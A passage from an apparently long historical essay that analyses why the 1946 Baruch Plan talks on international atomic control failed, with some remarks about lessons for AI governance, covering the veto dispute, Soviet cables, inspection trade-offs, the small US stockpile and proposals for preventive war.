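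| Who gives up what first | The United States gives up some information, then all states open their uranium deposits; no date for the bombs | The same order, with American bombs going once controls and punishments work | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| Who punishes | No fixed penalties; other states respond as they see fit | Penalties fixed by treaty, with no veto; no named enforcer | Each state under its own law; the Security Council, with the veto |

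### The argument over the veto

Gromyko rejected any change to the veto in his first speech and kept to that position. He argued that the Security Council depended on unanimity among the great powers and that removing this requirement would violate the Charter. The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to keep the veto, since without one it could expect to lose any contested vote about its own conduct.

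The American columnist Walter Lippmann, Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace and Acheson also thought Baruch was wrong to insist on removing the veto over punishments, because a veto means little once a treaty has broken down and war is the only sanction left. If the Soviet Union seized an Authority plant and started making bombs, a Security Council without a veto could vote ten to one to punish it. Economic penalties would be unlikely to stop a government that had already decided to risk this much, so the other powers would have to choose whether to fight. With a veto, the Soviet Union could block the resolution, but the other powers would face the same choice, since they do not need the Council's permission to defend themselves. Baruch's clause would therefore add little to American security while giving the Soviet Union a strong reason to refuse the whole plan.

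After a discussion with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home in April, Hancock, a member of Baruch's team, wrote that it would strain "the moral fibre of America" to punish a rule-breaking country with an atomic attack. He called this the crux of the issue. A treaty clause could not settle in advance whether Americans would be willing to launch such an attack.

Acheson also thought that the public was confusing inspection with enforcement. In a conversation that autumn, which an adviser to the American delegation recorded (Ross, in *Memorandum of Conversation*), he insisted on a clear distinction between them. A veto over inspection could wreck the system by letting a state stop the Authority from discovering a violation, whereas a veto over punishment would operate only after the violation was known.

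Baruch replied that only would-be violators wanted a veto. In June he had argued that people wanted "an international law with teeth in it" and would not believe in a treaty that merely renounced the bomb, because earlier renunciations without guarantees had failed.

His remark about would-be violators is a poor argument, since a state that expects to be outvoted may want a veto without planning to cheat. The case for penalties is stronger for small offences than for large ones. Nobody would go to war because a government obstructed an inspector or ran a laboratory without a licence, but agreed penalties that it could not block might make it back down. The critics were right about a great power that had decided to build bombs. The Commission came close to admitting this in its first report, adopted in December 1946, which said that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence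 under the Charter, which states can exercise without waiting for a vote in the Council.

### From the summer talks to the vote

The American delegation submitted three papers in July to explain its plan. Gromyko answered later that month that the Soviet Union could not accept the proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". With the political talks stuck, the delegates asked a Scientific and Technical Committee whether effective control was possible.

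The scientists reported in October that they found no basis in the available facts for supposing that control was technologically unfeasible, but they did not address the politics. Most of their information came from American publications, and the Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the data were limited and incomplete. The report still gave the delegates something they could all discuss, and a second committee spent the autumn working out safeguards for each stage of production.

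The Soviet position then began to shift. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 29 October Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly. But on 7 November he proposed to Stalin that the Soviet Union also call for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later. Molotov also accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, without a veto.

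The United States showed no real inclination to change its position in these six months, but the Soviet Union made concessions on paper. By December the Soviet Union accepted inspection and no longer asked for a veto over the inspectors' daily work. It still wanted the ban to come first, in a separate convention, and still refused to give up the veto over punishment. The Department of Energy history misses the Soviet concessions when it says that neither side showed the least inclination to alter its position.

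Baruch chose to force a decision before the end of the year, when some members would leave the Commission. At a meeting on 8 November, Acheson agreed with Baruch's aides that they should begin with the fundamentals of international control rather than the easy questions (Lindsay, 1946, *Memorandum of Conversation*). Five days later the Commission resolved to send a report to the Security Council by 31 December, and on 5 December Baruch submitted his proposals for its contents. On 17 December Gromyko stopped taking part in the discussion, saying that he needed more time to study the proposals.

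A working committee approved every clause except those on the veto, which it left to the full UN Atomic Energy Commission. Some delegations looked for wording that would have the same effect without using the word "veto". The committee's draft went to the Commission on 30 December and opens its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946).

Kihss (1946) described the meeting that day in the *New York Herald Tribune*. Gromyko spoke first. He objected that the draft placed control within the framework of the United Nations rather than the Security Council, asked for the removal of the veto clause, and proposed going through the American text item by item. Baruch moved that the Commission adopt the report. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have shown how much the members agreed on, but he did not press it. The Polish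 ambassador, Oscar Lange, said he would abstain because the plan lacked the agreement of the five great powers, though he recognised the work behind it.

The Commission, where no member had a veto, voted at 3:27 p.m. The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Some later accounts wrongly place the vote in the Security Council. The Department of Energy history dates the vote to 31 December, the deadline for the report.

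Kihss called the result a triumph for the American plan and the veto over punishments "the only major item of divergence". He was too optimistic, since Gromyko had again demanded a separate ban that morning. Truman also overstated the result when he told Baruch that the proposal had been "accepted" by ten votes to nothing (Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*), since the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Council.

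Baruch left his post on 4 January 1947, saying that the regular American representative at the United Nations should now present the case. In March the Security Council sent the problem back to the Commission. The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments to the first report, but the Commission did not accept them. In June the Soviet Union published its most detailed plan. It proposed an International Control Commission under the Security Council, which would periodically inspect mines and plants that states continued to own and carry out special inspections when it suspected a violation. It could recommend punishments, but the Council would decide on them. This was close to the system of inspected national plants that the consultants had rejected a year earlier.

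The Soviet Union voted against the Commission's second report in September 1947. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution to approve all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in the autumn in a nonbinding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions.

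## Why did the talks fail, and could they have succeeded?

The talks of 1946 would probably have failed no matter who presented the American plan. When Baruch spoke in June, the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb was ten months old, and the American officials in charge were losing interest in any agreement that required them to give up much. The four common explanations for the failure are that Baruch's terms spoiled a workable plan, that Stalin would have refused any plan, that Washington never meant to give up the bomb, and that no plan could have satisfied both sides. The last explains the most, although it depends partly on what Stalin and Truman wanted.

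### Baruch's terms

If Baruch caused the failure, a better negotiator might have reached an agreement. He certainly made agreement harder by insisting on punishments that no country could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he also left himself little room to compromise by telling the American public how much the veto issue mattered.

But the Soviet government objected just as strongly to parts of the plan that Baruch had inherited. The first detailed attack in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, focused on the plan's stages, which would let the United States go on making atomic bombs through most of the transition. Acheson's committee had refused to set any date for stopping, whereas Baruch had at least named the conditions. Skobeltsyn, the physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American". That worry applies more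 to the Authority the consultants had designed, which would have owned mines and reactors inside the Soviet Union, than to a body that only inspected.

The talks did not improve after Baruch left in January 1947. By the middle of that year Oppenheimer, the main author of the original plan, had decided that the United States could not negotiate with the Soviet Union. He visited Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to ask him to withdraw from the talks. In November 1948 the Soviet delegation received draft instructions, listed in Holloway's Wilson Center article, on a proposed system of production quotas. The Soviets still held that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

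The Acheson–Lilienthal Report may also look better than it was because few of the scientists best placed to find its weak points examined it closely. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, argues that American scientists in 1946 put far more energy into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than into analysing the plans for international control.

### Stalin and the Soviet bomb

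Stalin started a small atomic programme in late 1942 or early 1943, after hearing from his own scientists and from spies about the British and American work. In September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, complained about the lack of support to Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, calling the situation "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima.

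On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission, with Soviet support. The next evening Stalin met Kurchatov at the Kremlin for an hour. Molotov, who would direct Soviet diplomacy on atomic control that autumn, also attended. According to Kurchatov's notes, translated in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), Stalin told him that small-scale work was not worth the time, that he should proceed "on a Russian scale", and that he would have the utmost help. They also discussed using German experts and factories, and improving the scientists' living conditions, including by providing country houses and cars.

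This does not prove that Stalin would have refused every offer. The United States also went on building bombs during the talks, and a government can run a weapons programme as insurance and still be willing to trade it away. The secret cables of autumn 1946 are better evidence of what Stalin was willing to trade.

In a letter of 12 October 1946, Skobeltsyn complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and urged it to be more active. The letter went to Beria as well as to Molotov, so the head of the bomb project knew about the proposed change of line. Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, gave his own reason for adding international control to the Soviet proposals. ("Druzhkov" was Stalin's cover name while he was staying at Sochi.) Molotov wrote that American delegates and newspapers were "bombarding" the Soviet plan because it lacked international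 control, which the Americans regarded as the main advantage of their own draft. The new point was one long sentence, and he added that the delegation would have to work out something more specific if the Assembly adopted it.

Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, replied two days later that he agreed and that control of a ban on atomic weapons "can and should be constant". But he thought it would be more advantageous to attach the American proposal on control to the Soviet one, so that the two could pass as a "Russian-American proposal". He left the choice to Molotov.

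The cables can support a hopeful reading, because Stalin accepted permanent international control of an atomic ban in a secret message, where he had no audience to impress. Even before then, when a Soviet scientist signed the UN technical report describing control as feasible, The Spectator's *Towards Atomic Control* (1946) described the signature as the first sign that Moscow might be changing its position.

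However, the control that Stalin accepted would have constrained him little. It would have enforced a ban that first took away American bombs, and it would have operated under the Security Council, where he had a veto. Neither he nor Molotov discussed foreign ownership of Soviet plants or a different order of steps. They shifted their position for reasons of publicity. Holloway's Wilson Center article concludes that the two men followed the negotiations carefully, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise the American plan while offering a coherent alternative.

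Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." Late recollections are weak evidence, and Holloway warned elsewhere that Gromyko's memoirs need careful handling. But Gromyko had blamed the Americans for the deadlock in 1946, so he had no obvious reason to invent an admission that the Soviets would not have settled either.

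The strongest argument that Stalin would have refused any plan comes from the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, on whom Zaidi and Dafoe rely for much of their account of the Soviet side. In Craig and Radchenko's telling, Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or offset the American bomb with other forces such as a larger army. A government accepts foreign inspectors only if it fears the alternative more, and Stalin apparently did not fear an arms race that much.

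### Who in Washington meant it

American supporters of international control wanted different things from it, and for some, at least, giving up the bomb was a real aim. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed their plan could work, and most of the scientists who campaigned for it did too. Vannevar Bush's proposal of November 1945 would have ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses, and Secretary of State Byrnes adopted a modified version.

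Other supporters backed negotiations for tactical reasons. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the country needed either a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" or, together with dependable allies, "exclusive supremacy". Officials who thought like him wanted to be seen trying to negotiate because the idea was popular, and they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department and away from Congress. Baruch and his team thought their plan already conceded as much as the United States safely could. They preferred no deal to a softer one because they expected the country to dominate in atomic weapons for decades even without a deal.

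Truman was somewhere in between. He was interested enough in early 1946 to let Acheson's committee draw up a proposal and to send one to the United Nations. By mid-1946 he had decided that concessions were the wrong response to an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. He also believed, largely because Groves had told him so, that the American atomic monopoly would last a long time.

According to the Department of Energy history, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or on the order of the stages. They saw the Soviet troops in Europe as a threat while the United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces, and they would not surrender the atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

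"Never meant to give up the bomb" is therefore too strong a description of American policy in late 1945, but it fairly describes what most of the officials running the talks wanted by the summer of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite a harsher view, from Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid*, that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. His conduct fits equally well with a simpler account, that he would have welcomed an agreement as long as the United States had to give up very little. Stalin never accepted the offer, so nobody knows whether Congress would have agreed to give up the bombs.

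Each government distrusted the other and could see that it was distrusted in return. In October 1945 TASS, the Soviet news agency, compiled a digest of foreign press reports. It included a *New York Herald Tribune* item in which the scientist Irving Langmuir warned that international control would never come about if Russian research advanced while American research stood still. In February 1946 the news broke that Soviet spies had been collecting atomic secrets, and support for control fell sharply among the American public and officials. Gromyko recalled that Stalin expected Truman to keep his bombs, which gave Stalin one more reason to want his own. If only one government had changed its position, the talks would probably still have failed.

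### Who would go first

Even if both governments had been sincere, they would have had to agree on what each would give up and when. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game in a criticism of the plan that became public in September 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union held "only two cards": the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Wallace argued that Baruch's plan asked Moscow to show both its cards at once, after which Washington would decide whether to keep playing.

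Information is awkward to give up first because disclosure cannot be undone. A government that has shown foreign geologists its uranium deposits cannot hide them again if the agreement collapses, but one that has given up its bombs can build more if it has kept its plants. The table shows what each government would have held if control had broken down after the first stage.

| Order of steps | The United States would hold | The Soviet Union would hold |
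|---|---|---|
| American: survey uranium first, give up bombs last | All its bombs and plants, and knowledge of Soviet deposits | Mostly theoretical facts about atomic energy, and mines that were no longer secret |
| Soviet: destroy bombs first, settle inspection later | Plants and trained staff, but no bombs | Everything it had before, including the secrecy of its programme |

Each side proposed a sequence of steps that would leave it better off if the agreement collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the American sequence as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away halfway through and lost very little. Baruch objected to a Soviet veto in the Security Council, though his own timetable gave the United States something similar.

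The parties could have cut the stages into smaller pieces and exchanged them one at a time, for example by scrapping some bombs each time the geologists finished a region. They would then have had to agree on how many bombs to scrap for each region, and they valued the American lead very differently. If Groves was right that the monopoly would last twenty years, giving it up meant losing twenty years of advantage. If Stalin expected his own bomb in four or five years, he would have made concessions only for those years. The United States would then have asked for about four or five times what the Soviet government thought the lead was worth. No one wrote down such a calculation in 1946, but the disagreement over timing was real, and it would have affected every exchange.

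The State Department had tried a looser arrangement in December 1945. A committee under two officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, kept Bush's stages but allowed each one to begin before the previous one was complete. That would have let the Soviet Union see some American concessions sooner, but it did not settle when the United States would give up its bombs.

### Inspection as a military risk

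The other structural problem would have remained even if the timetable had been fair. To trust an agreement, a state needs to see enough of its rival's territory to be sure that no secret weapons programme exists, but seeing that much would also show it where to attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), and Zaidi and Dafoe apply it to 1946.

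On this argument, an inspection agreement is possible only if the least access that would reassure the United States is no greater than the most access the Soviet Union could grant without making itself dangerously easy to attack. Otherwise, every possible arrangement is either too weak for the United States or too intrusive for the Soviet Union, and better drafting cannot help.

In 1946 *a* was large. The Soviet Union covered a sixth of the world's land surface and was closed to foreigners, and no government had satellites yet. One hidden set of plants could have produced a bomb while the United States was disarming. *b* was small, because the United States had the only atomic bombs and the aircraft to carry them. A complete list of Soviet mines, reactors and separation plants would have given American war planners the target list they lacked, a danger Wallace raised with Truman in July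 1946. Foreign staff moving freely around the country might also have threatened Stalin's hold on his police state.

The Authority did not offer a way around this, since its geologists and engineers would have needed the same access.

Americans had a milder version of the same worry, because even talking could disclose secrets such as the effort to corner the world's uranium. In April 1946 the embassy in Moscow warned in a telegram that without careful safeguards, the Soviet delegation might learn more from contacts with its American counterparts than Washington wished to tell it (U.S. State Department, 1946). But nobody could have used an inspection report to bomb Oak Ridge in 1946, so openness was much less dangerous for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

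Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence. Their judgement is specific to 1946, because the monitoring the United States needed (*a*) and the monitoring the Soviet Union could tolerate (*b*) both depend on circumstances. A Soviet Union that could retaliate would have feared inspection less, which raises *b*. A United States less afraid of the Soviet army would have worried less about a little cheating, which lowers *a*. The trade-off therefore adds to the explanations based on fear and distrust by describing how these would have blocked an agreement between governments that both wanted one.

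### The openings of 1944 and 1945

If the terms were hopeless by June 1946, an earlier approach might have met better conditions. Officials and scientists had proposed or attempted one at least three times.

When Niels Bohr asked Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell Stalin about the atomic project, the Soviet Union was an ally and nobody had a bomb to give up. His July memorandum to Roosevelt warned of an arms race and asked for a full exchange of information, a "guarantee of common security" and cooperation among scientists. He did not address stages, verification, raw materials or the future of existing plants. He left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impact, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the main effect was to suggest to the president that Bohr might be a security risk.

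Telling Stalin in 1944 would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, and it might have prevented some later suspicion between the two countries. It would also have avoided Wallace's problem, because neither side yet had a bomb. But Stalin did not yet take the bomb seriously enough to fund his own scientists properly, as Kurchatov complained that September. A government unwilling to spend much on a bomb had little reason to open its territory to prevent one. Hiroshima made leaders on both sides take international control seriously, but it also gave the United States the monopoly that made control so hard to arrange.

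In December 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson wanted something in return for sharing atomic information with the Soviet Union, such as a more liberal regime in Moscow. By the Trinity test in July 1945, he thought the United States should force the Soviet Union to liberalise before cooperating with it at all. By September he had dropped that condition as unrealistic and was more worried about the bomb itself. He proposed a covenant between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union in which the Soviets would agree not to develop atomic weapons, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. He presented the idea to the cabinet just before he retired, and some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

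*Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), a blog post, argues that Stimson's approach might well have led to an agreement that checked the spread of nuclear weapons. The covenant he proposed avoided some of the later trouble because it needed no vote in a United Nations that the Soviet government considered hostile, and it did not send foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Stimson had given no thought to safeguards or punishments. The United States would have had to rely on Stalin's word within weeks of his ordering a crash programme to build a bomb. He could have signed and continued in secret, and Washington would have had no agreed way to find out.

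Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would strengthen his position in negotiations with the Soviets. When it did not, he turned to cooperation and took the looser Cohen–Pasvolsky plan to the foreign ministers' meeting in Moscow in December 1945. He left key passages on the stages out of the proposal he presented there, which upset Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them. This was probably the least demanding version of international control that an American government ever offered the Soviet Union.

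Moscow agreed easily to the UN commission, which committed it only to talks. Kurchatov's meeting with Stalin came a month later. In Washington, Byrnes had kept powerful and sceptical members of Congress out of his atomic diplomacy, and they undermined him. He also had no detailed plan to follow up with, because serious American work on control had started only after the bomb became public in August. The political climate worsened while Acheson's consultants were drafting one. In February and March 1946, the spy revelations emerged, the Soviet Union missed a deadline for leaving Iran, and Churchill gave his speech about an "iron curtain" across Europe. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, also sent his "Long Telegram", which argued that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. By the time the consultants' plan was ready in mid-March, many of the people whose approval it needed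 no longer trusted the Soviet Union.

Some writers place the lost opportunity earlier still, with Roosevelt's death in April 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe think he would probably have handled atomic diplomacy differently from Truman. Craig and Radchenko doubt that his survival would have helped. They think Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his, and that Churchill had strongly influenced Roosevelt's atomic policy.

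### How much would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined. They mean that several causes pushed towards the same result, so removing any one of them would have left enough of the others to produce it. Clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have led to control, in their view. Agreement would have needed a very different world, and they suggest five ways in which it might have differed:

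- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world beside the United States.
- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are roughly equal in both conventional and atomic forces, which makes an even-handed bargain easier to find.
- Policymakers look much further ahead, or fear an arms race far more.
- The United States halts the Soviet programme by a preventive strike or some other form of coercion.

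The third item conflicts with the plot that AI writers often take from the episode, in which one side's lead creates the chance for control. In 1946 the American lead was a large part of the problem. It caused the quarrel over stages, made inspection dangerous for the Soviet Union, and led many Americans to think they could do without a deal. The lead would have helped only if the United States had been willing to use it to impose control by force, as in the last item. The fourth item is the premise of shared alarm. Many Americans were alarmed in 1946, but Stalin apparently was not, and American officials who expected to stay ahead were less frightened than the public.

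"Overdetermined" may be slightly too strong. As Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, the causes they list are not independent, because the structural obstacles tended to weaken support for control in both countries and to confuse policymaking. If one underlying condition produced most of the others, changing it might have changed a great deal at once. For example, the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have taken a more accommodating line towards the United States.

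Zaidi and Dafoe allow for this kind of accident, warning that the episode is a single case in which one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the outcome. They therefore advise against treating the failure itself as the main evidence, and recommend studying how the participants formed their beliefs and reacted to new information. Most of the evidence for such a study is American, because historians have had far fewer Soviet sources. The conclusion that Stalin would have refused any plan rests on a few cables, one set of notes and the memories of people who served him.

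## What did the American monopoly achieve, and when did control come?

The atomic monopoly did not enable the United States to impose control on the Soviet Union. For most of the four years it lasted, the United States had few bombs, most of its leaders did not know how few, and its planners could not locate the Soviet plants they would have had to destroy. Control came later through partial agreements, mostly between 1957 and 1972, and none of them took bombs, mines or plants out of national hands as the 1946 plans would have done. This counts against the idea, common in AI scenarios, that whoever is far ahead can press the others into signing an agreement.

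### A small and secret stockpile

| Year | Bombs in the American stockpile | Built that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 |

These totals come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Zaidi and Dafoe give a slightly lower number, about seven, for the end of 1946. The difference may come from counting before or after July of that year, when the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini. Both numbers overstate the arsenal's readiness, because in early 1947 it probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. Production rose sharply only in 1948, little more than a year before the monopoly ended.

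The war plans bore little relation to these numbers. In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee, a group of staff officers, chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and calculated that the Air Corps would need 98 bombs to attack them and another 98 in reserve. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the total of 196 in one place as a requirement, which would be a request for more production, and in another as the number the planners assumed they already had, which would be a serious blunder. The total was more than twenty times the stockpile that year, and by the Department of Energy's count the stockpile did not pass 196 until 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The bombers' planned bases also had no atomic storage and no pits for loading the weapons.

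The planners did not know the real number of bombs because General Groves had divided the Manhattan Project into compartments, and few people knew about more than one. Curtis LeMay, then a senior officer on the Air Staff, complained in 1946 that he could not plan deliveries without knowing how many bombs there were or what kind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally protested that Groves was withholding intelligence from them. Staff officers were not even certain under what conditions they would be allowed to use the bomb.

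Truman did not have a clear idea of the number in 1946 either. When David Lilienthal, by then head of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, gave him an inventory in 1947, Truman was visibly shocked at how few bombs there were. He had therefore turned against concessions in mid-1946 without knowing how small the arsenal was. It is impossible to say whether the true figure would have changed his mind, since he also relied on Groves's forecast of a long monopoly.

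Congress had to wait longer to learn the size of the stockpile. Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, still did not know it in 1949. "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" he asked in a speech that the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes. He said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew.

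Secrecy's one real advantage was that it hid American weakness from Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe list revealing how few bombs existed among the risks the United States took by negotiating at all. But the government also concealed the country's strength from its own president and planners, so it could not judge how hard it could bargain.

### What Americans thought the Soviet Union could do

From November 1945, Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this forecast on judgements about uranium and Soviet industry, both of which were wrong.

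In September 1944 he had predicted that the United States and its partners could control 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. In December 1945 he claimed that they controlled 97 percent of world uranium output and 65 percent of the thorium supply. He assumed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore, and that using it quickly would take a "revolution in extraction techniques" beyond Soviet abilities. But the 97 percent figure covered only mines already in operation. The Soviet government opened new ones at home and took ore from Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, which its army had occupied at the end of the war.

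Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948 that Soviet industry compared to American industry like an oxcart to an automobile. Many officials in Washington agreed. According to a wartime joke, the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Early American analysts also assumed that Soviet engineers could not match the Manhattan Project in working on many parts of the problem at once.

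Even rough figures are enough to check the economic side of this argument. The researcher Carl Shulman, whose calculation Zaidi and Dafoe report in a footnote, compared Soviet output in 1946, about $665 billion in 2011 dollars, with the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $48 billion. Soviet output that year was roughly 14 times the cost of the project, so copying it over four years would have taken less than 2 percent of annual output. That was a heavy burden for a country rebuilding after the war, but a dictator who had made the bomb his priority could impose it. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one.

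Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard had come much closer to the truth. They thought that the Soviet Union could find good ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point in 1944 and 1945. Groves did not share his strongest evidence, the effort to buy up the world's uranium, because he regarded it as a state secret. He could win an argument by telling his opponents that they did not know what he knew. His access to secret information also led the public to give his predictions more weight than anyone else's.

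Groves also helped the Soviet programme without meaning to. In August 1945 he supported the publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had made the bomb, partly to justify the money spent and partly to mark what people could safely discuss. He thought it would be of little use to the Soviets, but their secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned the unforeseen "poisoning" of the Hanford reactors, in which a by-product of the reaction had choked it off. Groves cut the reference from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two could see what he had removed.

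The forecast of a long monopoly also influenced other plans. One set of American war plans, code-named Pincher, assumed that the monopoly would most probably last until 1956. In late 1946 the Air Force dismissed reports that Soviet engineers were copying the B-29, the bomber that had attacked Hiroshima. It began to worry only when three of the copies flew at an air show near Moscow in 1947. Many officials were so sure of the American lead that they opposed funding a system to detect Soviet atomic tests.

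The United States built a detection system anyway. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and early in September an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the northern Pacific. The American public had made the opposite mistake from Groves. In October 1947, about 60 percent of those polled thought Russia was already making atomic bombs in quantity.

### Using the monopoly by threat or by war

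Short of war, the monopoly brought the United States little identifiable benefit. Wu concludes that the bomb's power made it "an unusable weapon" for influencing the shifts of alignment in those years. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary became communist states while only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The bomb may have deterred something worse, such as an attack on Western Europe, but we can't know whether one would otherwise have happened. Control would also have required making a rival open its mines to foreigners and keep them open for decades, which is harder than deterring it from invading a neighbour.

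Some Americans and Britons therefore wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Zaidi and Dafoe include among them the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, and Ely Culbertson, a campaigner for a stronger international order. The political theorist James Burnham argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) for political subversion to bring down the communist state and, if that failed, air strikes on Soviet military targets.

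In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot made the proposal that bears most directly on control. He wanted the United States to threaten to use atomic bombs against Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

What the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist in the First World War, proposed is disputed. David Blitz, a Russell scholar whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, reports that Russell called on the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. A member of the audience at one of his speeches remembered him saying that America should attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, because a later war would be far worse. Russell for a time denied having favoured preventive war. In a 1959 BBC interview he said that he had wanted strong pressure on the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch proposal, and had thought that war might be necessary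 if it kept refusing. That position is close to Eliot's. A threat, unlike an attack, is meant to get an agreement without fighting, but the difference is smaller than it looks because a government that makes such a threat has to be ready to carry it out.

Suppose Truman had sent Eliot's ultimatum in 1948, when the United States had 50 bombs, and Stalin had refused. American bombers would have had to find the Soviet atomic plants, which were scattered over a huge country, and the planners had so little intelligence that they struggled to choose targets. To enforce the Baruch Plan by bombing, the United States needed the list of Soviet plants that the plan's inspectors would have drawn up. Any plants that survived would have kept working, and the two countries would have been at war.

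The United States could not have won that war quickly. Its army had shrunk from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, according to *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, an encyclopedia article from American Foreign Relations. The Soviet army had also demobilised, but it kept 175 divisions. The Western powers had about 375,000 soldiers occupying Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in Western Europe outside Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that Soviet forces would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They estimate millions of deaths on the Soviet side and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, though they call these estimates crude and give no clear source.

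Even if Stalin had given in, he could have admitted the inspectors and then obstructed them. Washington would have had to threaten war again over a locked door or a missing shipment of ore. Each threat would have been less believable than the last, and once he had a bomb, they would have lost most of their force.

Public opinion was another, weaker obstacle. Americans were tired of war and wanted the soldiers home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. But a 1947 poll found that a majority would have been willing to start an atomic war.

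Overconfidence may have mattered as much as restraint. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for many years had no reason to hurry, and many believed that alliances and economic aid to Europe would contain Soviet expansion without a war. Support for a preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950. In February 1950, *Newsweek* reported that members of Congress were starting to discuss what had been "an almost forbidden subject". The Soviet Union had tested its bomb six months earlier, so by the supporters' own reasoning the best time for such a war had already passed.

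Zaidi and Dafoe think that a strike on Soviet atomic plants could have become a realistic option if policymakers had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where the plants were. They count a successful strike among the few routes that might have led to international control. But a strike alone would only have prolonged the American monopoly. International control would also have required the United States to submit its own plants to an international body when it had the least need to.

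### Was 1946 the last chance?

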